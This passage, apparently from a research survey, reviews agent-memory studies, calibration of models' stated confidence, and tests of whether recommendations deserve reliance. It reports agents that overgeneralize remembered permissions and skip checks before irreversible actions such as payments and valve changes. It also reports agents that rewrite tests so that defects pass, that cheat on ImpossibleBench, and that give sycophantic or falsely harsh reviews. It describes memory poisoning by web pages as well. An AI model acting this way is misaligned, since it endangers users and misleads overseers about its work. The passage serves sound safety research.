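When a search finds a passage or a name, MemIR follows its links to claims and discards any result that isn't linked to a claim. The answering model then receives each selected claim with its passages and dates. In one example, the search returns an earlier plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM. MemIR selects the later claim as the answer and keeps the earlier one only for contrast.

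On BEAM-100K, a benchmark with 400 questions about very long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the best competing system. It did better at resolving contradictions (32.3 against 20.6) and at declining to answer when the evidence was missing (37.5 against 25.0), though both scores are still low. On LoCoMo, another test of conversational memory, it led on three of four kinds of question when GPT-4.1-mini ran the system. It did worse than the best competitor on the fourth kind, which requires combining several facts. Jin, Wang and colleagues say that results on these questions still depend heavily on the answering model.

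These scores measure answer quality, not how often a source gets lost. MemIR also searches and ranks memories differently from competing systems, so its treatment of sources may not explain all of the improvement. The rule about supporting passages guarantees only that a passage exists. A model could still misread the passage when it writes the claim, or the passage could be false.

MemIR also doesn't settle what an agent may do on the basis of a claim. The claim that the user lives in Seattle would satisfy the rule, with the third party's report as its supporting passage. An agent that reads the passage can tell the user where the information came from, and that is enough for a good answer. To decide whether it may change her address, the agent also needs to know whether such a report is enough to authorize the change.

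## What happens when a remembered instruction is applied outside its original situation?

Even an instruction that came from the user may have been about a different job. Suppose the operator at the waterworks asks an agent to delete an old log file. When the agent asks her to confirm, she tells it to go ahead without checking with her, and it saves a note that she doesn't want to confirm actions. A month later, it changes a relief valve's setting without asking. Zhan and colleagues' labels would not have prevented this, because the permission did come from the user.

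In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac, Griffiths and Lampinen study memory traps, in which an agent overgeneralizes from a harmless interaction and then behaves unsafely or unreliably on a later task. This can happen without anyone attacking the agent, and even when the memory is accurate.

### Writing too broadly and reading too broadly

The definition uses three sets of situations. For a history $H$, a memory $m$ and an agent $\pi$:

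- $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ contains the situations in which the preference or procedure learned from the history is warranted;
- $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ contains the situations that the memory's stated scope covers;
- $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ contains the situations in which the agent acts on the memory.

The agent overgeneralizes when writing if the stated scope exceeds what the history warrants:

$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

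It overgeneralizes when reading if it acts on the memory in a situation that lies outside both the history's scope and the memory's own.

Two notes illustrate the difference. Let acting without asking be right in the original context $c_0$ and harmful everywhere else. The agent could save either of these:

$$m_{\text{full}}=(\text{act},c_0)\qquad m_{\text{gist}}=(\text{act},\cdot)$$

An agent that follows the full note exactly acts without asking only in the original situation, $c_0$, so it does no harm. If it has only the gist, it acts without asking everywhere, and its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to $P(x\neq c_0)$, the share of later situations that differ from $c_0$. Better notes would prevent this, but they would not help an agent that misreads the full note and acts without asking outside $c_0$.

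A raw transcript has, by definition, the same scope as the history, so any harm it causes must come from how it is read. Researchers can use this to separate the two errors.

### From deleted files to payment runs

Liang and colleagues had agents carry out 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file or revoking an unused development token. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected in one of six ways, for example by saying the agent didn't need to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

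A new session loaded the note automatically and gave the agent one of 300 simulated high-stakes jobs. In 200 of them, inspecting the environment revealed a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. A model judge's median stakes rating on a ten-point scale was 2 for the chores and 9 for the later jobs.

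Without memory, Anthropic's models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1 percent of runs. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the group of scenarios. The notes had this effect even though the prompt for the later jobs told the agents to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

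In one scenario, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply month-end payment settings that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. Without memory, the model never applied them unchecked in ten runs, but it did so in all ten runs with a note it had written after deleting some benchmark results.

The user's wording was part of the problem, since "you don't need to keep asking me" could fairly describe a general preference. But the notes also suppressed checks that the agent could run by itself, and a user's dislike of interruptions is no reason to skip those. The notes did about as much damage in everyday scenarios as in coding, although the original chores had all involved code. In one everyday scenario, Sonnet 4.6 canceled a care visit at which a carer would have given a client her glaucoma drops.

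### Transcripts compared with notes

The table covers the 200 jobs in which the agent should have asked the user, and averages the everyday and coding scenarios.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Self-written note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

For the first three models, notes caused considerably more harm than the transcripts they came from. For Opus 4.8, notes and transcripts caused equal harm, so better wording alone might not help it much.

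The kind of job also mattered. On 153 jobs that involved a single item, notes led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to act unsafely 4 to 20 times as often as transcripts did. In the other 47, the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83 percent of these runs, whether it had notes or transcripts. Liang and colleagues can't yet explain why transcripts do so much harm on batches. The agent may take the "reviewed" label to mean that no further check is necessary. Even without memory, Sonnet 5 acted unsafely in a third of these runs, although the other four models in the table rarely did.

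### Notes that look narrow

A model judge rated 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93.0 percent of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. When the user asked only for speed on one chore, just 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that chore. Those notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to between 51 and 72 percent.

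The breadth ratings did not consistently predict what the agents would do. Notes in the three narrowest levels led to unsafe actions in 79.1 percent of runs, compared with 86.0 percent for notes in the broadest level. GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule in only 15 percent of its permission notes, compared with 69 to 94 percent for the Claude models, but GPT-5.6's notes also raised its rate of unsafe actions.

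The wording of a note still has some effect on safety. When the memory file already held a long profile of the user's hobbies, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80.1 to 52.8 percent. The notes that did contain such a rule were as harmful as before. So a developer who reads an agent's notes can remove some of the worst ones, but has to test the agent on jobs outside the notes' scope to learn whether the rest are safe.

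### Kindness that hides errors and rigor that invents them

In a second set of experiments, users either told the agent about a painful event and asked for kindness, or described a setback caused by feedback that had failed to point out errors. The agent later reviewed their mathematics, arguments and poems. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| Notes from requests for | What the agent did later | Model | No memory | With notes |
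|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empathy** | Missed an error in the user's math | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| **Empathy** | Missed a fallacy in the user's argument | Fable 5 | 18.7% | 24.2% |
| **Empathy** | Preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 84.0% |
| **Rigor** | Asserted a flaw in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60.5% |
| **Rigor** | Preferred the user's stronger poem | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

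One of the empathy notes was about a user who had failed an exam. Opus 4.7 recorded that she had asked for kindness that night, and that it should lead with warmth when she was venting or hurting. In the later session, she only asked for comments on a probability problem, which she had answered with 12/221 instead of 11/221. The agent confirmed the wrong answer. The note called for warmth only when she was venting or hurting, so the agent seems to have extended that instruction while reading it.

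The rigor notes had larger effects, perhaps because 92 percent of them contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with 48 percent of the empathy notes. A user who wants strict feedback hasn't asked for false criticism, which also makes true criticism less useful. Suppose half of her arguments are sound and the agent flags every flawed one. Without memory, about 99 percent of Opus 4.7's flags would be correct. With rigor notes, which led it to flag 60.5 percent of sound arguments, only 62 percent would be correct (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.605) = 0.62). The study used only 40 sound arguments, but all five Claude models showed a large increase in false flags.

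### The wrong lesson from a stale test

A memory can also record a correct procedure that causes harm when an agent repeats it in a different situation. In the third set of experiments, agents repaired outdated software tests. The code was correct and read-only, and its history recorded an intentional change, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten such sessions, the agents' notes typically advised changing the test whenever it didn't match the code.

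The researchers then built 50 cases that reversed the situation, so that the code was broken and the test was right. In one, a permission check gave an unknown role an administrator's rights. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. The table shows how often each model instead changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect, and how the notes affected cheating on a separate benchmark.

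| Model | Hid the defect, no memory | With transcript | With notes | Rise in ImpossibleBench cheating with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% | 4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% | 16 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% | 19 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% | 45 points |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1 point |

In 79 percent of the altered tests, the agent had rewritten the expected value to match the faulty output. These tests pass while the defect remains and fail if someone fixes it.

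ImpossibleBench uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. With notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 percent, while Fable 5's rose only from 18 to 19 percent. These rates count every run that reached the limit of 300 messages as honest. Among runs that finished, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 60 to 95 percent and Fable 5's from 22 to 34 percent, a larger increase for Fable 5 than across all runs. In the rigor experiment, Fable 5 criticized 53.9 percent of the sound arguments.

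The rates also depend on a small number of notes, since each model produced only six sequences of notes for each number of sessions. Opus 4.8 hid 41 percent of the defects after ten repairs but 18 percent after fifteen, which is hard to explain except by differences between individual notes.

One of Opus 4.8's runs shows how a memory can regain influence after the agent has set it aside. The agent first said the task was unrelated to the small repositories in its notes, and it followed its instructions not to touch the tests. After its submission failed, it decided that the task matched its notes exactly and edited the test.

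### Recognizing better evidence and following the old preference

An agent may also mention the evidence against a remembered preference and follow the preference anyway. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who usually prefers a model called Atlas because it is familiar and quick to set up. She now needs accurate summaries of finance reports, and evidence in the conversation shows that another model, Boreal, preserves figures better. The agent acknowledged this advantage but still recommended Atlas.

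In another case, a user who had once been interested in the texts and rhythms of the Pacific Islands asked for resources on Indian classical music. The agent recommended suitable ones but linked them to the old interest. *MemSyco-Bench* counts this as a failure, though a mild one, since the user would still have received what she asked for.

Retrieving the right memory doesn't prevent these errors. In tests with the small model Qwen3-8B and three memory systems, 61 to 62 percent of all errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. On questions where the user had changed her preference, Qwen3-8B with the memory system Mem0 was right 53 percent of the time when the search returned only the new preference, and 26 percent when it also returned the old one. For the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 70 and 56 percent. The questions in the two groups may have differed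 in other ways, but the gap suggests that retrieving the old preference along with the new one makes a model less likely to answer correctly.

*OP-Bench* (2026) offers a possible reason. The models it examined gave more attention per token to retrieved memories than to the user's question, but attention weights are an imperfect guide to what determines an answer.

Xiang and colleagues call all of this memory-induced sycophancy. *PairPref* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy, which sacrifices truth to agree with the user, from the question of whether a preference suits the present task. An agent is sycophantic in this sense if it names Sydney as Australia's capital because the user associates the country with Sydney. The recommendation of Atlas is closer to a misapplied preference, because the user did prefer Atlas and the agent wrongly assumed that this preference should decide the matter.

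Simple instructions meant to prevent the misuse of memory can also make a model less accurate. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use preferences only when relevant and never to let them override evidence. With the full conversation available, its accuracy rose from 60 to 91 percent on conflicts between memory and evidence but fell from 60 to 43 percent on tasks that called for personalization. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered its average accuracy by 27 points. *PersistBench* (2026) likewise concludes that preventing such failures takes more than instructions in the prompt.

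### Why a true memory may not be enough

Suppose the agent at the waterworks had saved an accurate note that on 3 March the operator said it could delete an old log without checking with her. Because the permission came from the operator herself, the note is excellent evidence of what she wanted on 3 March. To justify setting the relief valve without asking, the agent also needs a reason to think she would say the same about the valve. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, the agent has preserved the observation, but no admissible rule leads from it to the action.

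A better record of the source can establish who gave a permission and when, which would prevent an agent from mistaking a third party's remark for the user's wish. But it can't show that the permission applies to the agent's current case, which the user may never have considered. The agent has to judge that from the present situation, including whether a mistake could be undone. Someone can restore a deleted log from a backup, but a badly set valve may ruin a pump.

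The stale tests follow the same pattern. In the first ten sessions, the agent was right to change the test because the code's history showed that developers had changed the code on purpose. The broken permission check also involved read-only code and a failing test, but there the documentation contradicted the code. The agent changed the test again, without the evidence of a deliberate code change that had justified doing so before.

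A memory can reasonably apply to more than an exact repetition of its original situation. If an operator allowed an agent to delete one old log, the agent has good reason to infer that it may delete another. Asking her again before deleting next week's log would be tiresome, and would probably misjudge what she wants. The inference becomes weaker as the new job differs in ways she would care about, and few differences matter more than whether the action is irreversible and affects other people.

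### Weighing the benefits

Agents need memory for much of what people want from them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, define the value that an agent $\pi$ gets from a memory $M$ as the loss it avoids:

$$V_\pi(M)=R(\pi,\varnothing)-R(\pi,M)$$

$R$ is the expected loss on later tasks, calculated first with an empty memory and then with $M$. The value can be negative because an agent may use a good memory badly.

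Memory clearly helped in the researchers' tests. On 500 questions about long chat histories, GPT-4.1-mini scored 9.8 percent without the history, 64.2 percent with a short summary and a few retrieved passages, and 66.2 percent with the complete history. Memory can also save money. On a different benchmark, DeepSeek Flash did slightly better with the summary and passages than with the complete history, and read less than a tenth as much text. Most of the researchers work at MemTensor, a company that builds memory systems, but other groups also report gains. *RPMem* (2026) improved five models by 6 to 20 points over the better of two alternatives, no history and full history. In *Leto* (2026), the benefit on linked shopping tasks grew from 1.3 points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth, because later choices depended on earlier ones. However, *Leto* was the only memory system in that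 comparison that helped more often than it harmed in all five kinds of task.

These benefits and the harms in *The Memory Trap* come from different kinds of test. Lin and colleagues mostly asked questions that the history helps to answer, whereas Liang and colleagues chose jobs outside the memory's scope and put a hazard in each one. The overall value of memory depends on how often an agent in normal use meets each kind of job, which neither study shows.

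Suppose an agent at the waterworks does 1,000 jobs a year, ten of which have a hidden hazard, and the operator saves a minute on each of the other 990 by not having to confirm it. An agent that skips the check on 80 percent of the hazardous jobs, as Sonnet 4.6 did with notes, will take eight unsafe actions a year. The memory is worth having only if an unsafe action takes up less than about two hours of her time on average (990 / 8 ≈ 124 minutes). For an agent that skips 5 percent of those checks, as Fable 5 did, the limit is 33 hours. A ruined pump could easily take up more than that.

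Users can avoid the danger without giving up the whole benefit. Liang and colleagues suggest that the software should ask the user before treating a remembered preference as permission for an irreversible action. If 50 of the 1,000 jobs are irreversible, including all ten with hazards, the extra questions would take 50 minutes a year. The software would have to recognize irreversible actions, which it can often do from the tool the agent calls, but it would not have to detect the hazard. It could still apply a remembered preference for short answers without asking.

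They also propose training models to preserve scope in their notes and to treat remembered preferences as evidence, not instructions, when the stakes are high, but they tested none of these remedies. The transcript results suggest that saving the scope will not be enough unless agents also respect it. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that attaches conditions to each memory for when to use or avoid it, then has a model check whether the situation meets them.

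The agent can't list every such condition when it writes the note, and people have similar trouble. In a study for *MemoSync* (2026), developers who switched projects usually copied their old instructions over with few changes, and the agents often behaved unexpectedly. *MemoSync* lets developers limit a transferred memory to the current session, then widen or narrow its scope as they see how it works in the new project. At the waterworks, the operator could start by waiving confirmation for old logs, then extend the waiver to other chores when the agent's questions about them become a nuisance.

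## How can one test whether a particular recommendation deserves reliance?

An operator who stops confirming an agent's routine actions still has to decide which of its recommendations to check. The agent's stated confidence would be a convenient guide if it were accurate. Researchers can test its accuracy by asking a model questions with known answers and comparing its stated confidence with how often its answers are correct.

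### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$$

Kalai and colleagues use a comparison inspired by Dawid. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance, and likewise for every other percentage she gives.

A calibrated model can still be unhelpful. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore use several measures:

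- **Expected calibration error** groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group.
- **The Brier score** averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

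The system described earlier answered 950 of 1,000 questions about pump ratings correctly, with 98 percent right for common pumps and 68 percent for rare ones. The table shows three ways it could report confidence in the same answers.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error (0 is best) | Brier score (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every pump | 0 | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| 98% for common pumps, 68% for rare ones | 0 | 0.039 | 0.78 |
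| 99% for common pumps, 90% for rare ones | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.78 |

The first version would never warn the operator about a rare pump. The last version is badly overconfident about rare pumps, but it would still show her which answers to check first. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside the other two measures.

### How good is models' stated confidence?

On multiple-choice questions, the best models now do about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, some of them unknowable, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

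Five of the models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent confidence. That guesser is perfectly calibrated, so the Brier score measures more than calibration. The claim in *ConfidenceBench* that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is also weaker than it sounds, because that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied for the best score to three decimal places.

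Confidence was much less reliable on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. They excluded eight that already had solutions and five that were badly stated. Over about three weeks, the model solved nine of the other 87, although its stated probabilities implied it would solve about 54.

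| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50 percent every time. But the AUROC was 0.714, and problems rated at 75 percent or higher were about three times as likely to be solved as the rest. A mathematician could therefore use the probabilities to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict success. The study probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model considers solvable will favor those where it has overestimated its chances. Some of the problems were also closely linked, so there were fewer independent successes than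 the total number of successes.

Training may be part of the cause. According to Kalai and colleagues, models are often calibrated after pre-training but can lose this in later training. They propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions, give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

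$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>t$$

With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain.

### A test for recommendations without a known answer

Measuring calibration requires known correct answers, which many recommendations lack. For these cases, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes testing how far a recommendation holds up when the question changes. The paper uses "epistemic warrant" to mean the range of contexts in which a recommendation has support. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it covers how far the support extends, but not what the support consists of.

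Suppose a model recommends one of two options in a context $S$. A refinement is a narrower context within $S$, and an extension is a broader or related one. If $S$ concerns managers, then HR managers are a refinement, while employees in general and HR employees are extensions. Vardi and Sedoc distinguish four categories:

- **No Warrant:** the recommendation lacks support in $S$.
- **Conditional Warrant:** it has support in $S$ but not in every reasonable refinement.
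- **Basic Warrant:** it has support in $S$ and every reasonable refinement, but not in every reasonable extension.
- **Strong Warrant:** it has support in all of them.

This can't be observed directly, so they estimate it with a "reliance certificate", which records how often the model's choice changes in four tiers of tests. One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Suppose a model recommends the laptop, and the tests produce these invented results:

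| Tier | Change to the question | Example | Choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T0** | None | Ask the same question again | 0 of 10 times |
| **T1** | Equivalent wording | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | 0 of 4 |
| **T2** | Narrower context | Engineering students, illustration students | 1 of 8 |
| **T3** | Wider or related context | Students of any age, high-school students | 3 of 8 |

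The laptop recommendation passes T0 and T1, where a change would have meant No Warrant. It fails T2 because the model recommends a tablet for illustration students, so the result is Conditional Warrant. The recommendation also changes in T3, but this would have affected the category only if the laptop had passed T2. Changes in T3 would then have meant Basic Warrant, and no changes would have meant Strong Warrant.

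The reason for the label is more useful here than the label itself. A college that sees the result knows to check what its students study before ordering 500 laptops. If they are all engineers, it can rerun the tests with engineering students as the starting context.

The rule is strict because one changed answer lowers the category as much as eight would. If a model gave a stray answer to 2 percent of queries, a recommendation that deserved Strong Warrant would pass all 30 tests only 55 percent of the time ($0.98^{30}$). The tests can also miss exceptions. If the recommendation failed under one in ten reasonable refinements, eight chosen at random would all miss the problem 43 percent of the time ($0.9^8$). Vardi and Sedoc suggest repeating queries to catch stray answers and getting help from people who know the subject to find better variations.

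### What the validation found

Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 questions on 22 topics and had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate the variations. Eighteen people compared 24 of the variations with the original questions, and a majority put 23 of them in the intended tier.

The researchers then tested whether the certificate could recover categories set in advance. They used 40 more questions, which experts in each field had either written to fit a category or checked against the category the researchers intended. The average result never fell as the intended category rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five of six models. The certificates matched the intended category exactly for 60 percent of questions with GPT-5.6 Sol but only 30 percent with GPT-4.1 nano, close to the 25 percent expected by chance, so a weak model is poorly suited to this test.

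In another test, 63 people answered the original 100 questions, with about 21 answers to each. Vardi and Sedoc expected people to agree more on questions where the recommendation had stronger warrant. If $n_1$ people chose one option and $n_2$ the other, their measure of consensus was

$$c=\frac{|n_1-n_2|}{n_1+n_2}$$

Stronger certificates went with greater consensus for all seven models tested. The correlation was significant for six of them, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how long people took to answer, which suggests it is not just a result of hard questions both dividing people and making models inconsistent.

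The earlier tiers accounted for most of the link with consensus. Adding the rewording tests to simple repetition significantly improved the prediction of consensus for six models, and adding narrower contexts improved it further for four. Adding wider contexts made no significant difference for any model, perhaps because few recommendations fell into the Basic category. The evidence is therefore weakest for the distinction between Basic and Strong.

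The certificate also provides information that a model's stated confidence does not. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100 percent confidence, but their choices changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated only 45 percent confidence in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but made the same choice in every test.

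### Does a stable recommendation have warrant?

Vardi and Sedoc draw on two conditions that philosophers have proposed for knowledge. Robert Nozick's condition, now called sensitivity, is that a person would not believe a claim if it were false. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson instead require safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Keith DeRose makes the idea a matter of degree. A person's position is stronger the more circumstances could differ from the actual ones with her belief still matching the truth.

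The damaged assistant that answers "6 bar" to every question about a pump's rating shows how sensitivity and safety differ. At a plant where every pump is rated at 6 bar, its answers are true but not sensitive, because it would also answer "6 bar" about a pump rated at 8 bar. Whether they are safe depends on how easily the plant could have bought an 8 bar pump.

Both conditions compare a belief with the truth in different circumstances, whereas the certificate compares a model's answers only with one another. Suppose an assistant has learned mostly from manufacturers' brochures and always recommends replacing a pump instead of repairing it. It would pass all four tiers and receive Strong Warrant because its answer never changes. An engineer could detect the bias by describing a new pump with a cheap worn seal, which would clearly be better to repair, and seeing whether the recommendation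 changes. Under the certificate, such a change would count against the recommendation.

Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could give every recommendation Strong Warrant. They advise organizations to test models on varied decisions and look for any whose certificates are always high or always low. This should expose a model that is stubborn about everything, but it could easily miss one that is biased about only one topic, such as pumps.

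More encouragingly, on the 30 questions for which experts had identified a better option, every model recommendation with a certificate above No Warrant matched the experts'. So no model was consistently wrong on these questions. To learn whether the certificate helps identify good recommendations, we would also need to know how often recommendations with No Warrant matched the experts'. Like a second model's approval, passing is informative only if good recommendations pass more often than bad ones.

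Human consensus can't show whether a particular recommendation deserves reliance. The formula measures how much people agreed with one another, not whether they agreed with the model. If everyone considered trains safer than motorcycles and a model consistently recommended the motorcycle, the case would still count in the certificate's favor. People can also disagree about a question that has a good answer. They split 14 to 8 over whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact per unit of energy, although the evidence clearly points to coal.

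The certificate also depends on which variations count as reasonable, which Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave undefined. They reply that Williamson and Nozick don't define closeness between possible situations either, and that testers must decide what is reasonable without regard to whether the recommendation survives. Otherwise, a vendor could earn Strong Warrant by choosing easy variations. When the researchers generated the variations with another model and different instructions, certificates still correlated with consensus, at 0.28 to 0.44. The overall pattern therefore doesn't depend on one set of variations, though an individual recommendation's category might.

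They mainly reply to such objections that warrant, in their sense, concerns the scope of support, not correctness, and that the certificate is only one input to a decision. This is a fair defense of the T2 and T3 tests, which can show where a recommendation stops applying. It is a weaker defense of the claim that a recommendation has any support, because a model's consistency can't establish that without some evidence that the model judges such matters well.

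Failing the early tests is easier to interpret. If a model changes its recommendation when someone swaps the order of the options, its choice gives the user little reason to prefer either one. Even so, the recommendation may be right. Everyone surveyed thought hotels in resort areas are usually nicer than those near airports, but Llama 3.1 8B's recommendation on that question received No Warrant.

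### What the system must offer the user

The certificate examines a model's answers without considering the person who has to act on them. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask what a system must provide for a particular user's reliance on a particular output to have warrant. Besides accuracy, they set three conditions:

- **Epistemic humility** means that the system indicates the limits of its competence and what to do about them, and continues to do so when the user asks for confirmation.
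- **Epistemic access** means that the user can check whether the evidence supports the claim, see how the system selected it, and challenge the output.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice** means that the system does not discount people's knowledge or evidence because of who they are.

Each condition has its own threshold, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another. Karnatak and colleagues therefore oppose relying on a single trust score, which could hide a serious failure.

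Magesh and colleagues found that three AI legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. Some of these answers cited a real source that did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly check whether a cited case exists, but she has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

For the third condition, they cite a study in which Wilson and Caliskan changed only the names on résumés. The models ranked résumés with White-associated names higher in 85.1 percent of comparisons by race. This is an epistemic problem as well as an unfair one, because a recruiter may never see a low-ranked candidate's qualifications. A T1 test could detect this kind of fault, but only if someone thought to vary the names, and Vardi and Sedoc's procedure varies the options and the wording instead.

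It is sometimes less obvious whether a change should matter. In *IatroBench*, models gave more complete guidance when the same clinical case came from a physician rather than a patient. A tester who considers these the same decision would count the difference as a failure, but one who thinks physicians can safely use more information would not. Further queries cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what is reasonable.

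Karnatak and colleagues present their framework as normative and offer no validated measurements or fixed thresholds. A reliabilist would also deny that all three conditions are necessary, since a tested thermometer deserves reliance without any warning of its limits. The conditions are more convincing for a chat assistant, because users often can't tell when a question falls outside the range where the assistant is reliable.

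*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements for agents that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. The agents must demonstrate competence, which includes keeping related facts up to date. Their claims must be falsifiable, so an agent should be able to state the evidence for a conclusion and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. Like good inquirers, they must also be truthful, admit ignorance and revise mistaken claims. Marchal and colleagues add that agents should support people's long-term understanding, even when people would be satisfied with a quick answer.

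Neither framework supplies a ready-made test, but some of the requirements could become tests at the waterworks.

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| **Humility** | Ask about a pump that has no data sheet, then ask the assistant to confirm its answer. |
| **Access** | Time the operator while she checks whether a cited page supports a rating. |
| **Resistance to injustice** | Report the same knocking noise once as an engineer and once as an apprentice. |
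| **Competence** | Lower a pump's rating in the data sheet, then ask for the relief valve's setting. |
| **Falsifiability** | Ask what would change a recommendation, then make that change in a new session. |

The last test needs a new session because models' explanations of their answers may not reflect what produced them, as Vardi and Sedoc note. Suppose the assistant that always recommends replacing pumps states that it would recommend repair if only the seal were worn. If, in the new session, it still recommends replacing a pump with only a worn seal, the operator has found a bias that the certificate would have rated as Strong Warrant.

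## How can an agent record what supports a claim and what the claim may be used for?

An agent that retrieves a note can't rerun tests like these before it acts, so it depends on what the note records besides the claim. In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues list six things to record for every stored item. For a note that the transfer pump's limit is 6 bar, they would be:

- what permits the note to influence an action, such as the duty engineer's signature;
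- its scope, for example this pump with water below 40 degrees;
- whether a later entry may revise or replace it;
- its provenance, meaning the data sheet, the date and any summarizing since;
- how to undo its effects, which requires a list of the valve settings that relied on it;
- whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act.

One review coded 435 works and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving items than on governing them or recovering from bad ones.

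### Six questions about one memory

He and Yu propose a design for statements that an agent makes about itself, its user or people they deal with. For example, a web page may falsely claim that the user wants her data made public. If memory consolidation drops the source of that claim, the agent may later tell her, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

To prevent this, the design treats six questions separately. The table applies them to a memory that the duty engineer approved a relief-valve setting of 6 bar.

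| | Question | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Admission** | Is the approval in the agent's accepted memory? | Whether it is true or still valid |
| **Source authentication** | Did the engineer's account really send the message? | Whether the message is honest and accurate |
| **Evidential support** | Does the recorded evidence satisfy the plant's policy? | Whether the evidence is misleading |
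| **Stance** | Does the record present this as an observation, a report or a guess? | Whether it is correct |
| **Disclosure permission** | May the agent tell this contractor, for this purpose? | Whether it may tell anyone else |
| **Truth** | Did she approve the setting? | Nothing, but the system doesn't try to answer this |

Each item also has a role that records how it arose. Observations come from sensors and other capture devices, and reports come from authenticated messages. A model's guesses and uncertain interpretations count as unverified, as do unchecked web pages. No item can become an observation or a report if anything it depends on is unverified. The agent can therefore save a model's guess only as a hypothesis, and summarizing it cannot make it an observation. These roles stay with the item in memory, whereas Romanchuk and Bondar's classes apply to the tool that produced it.

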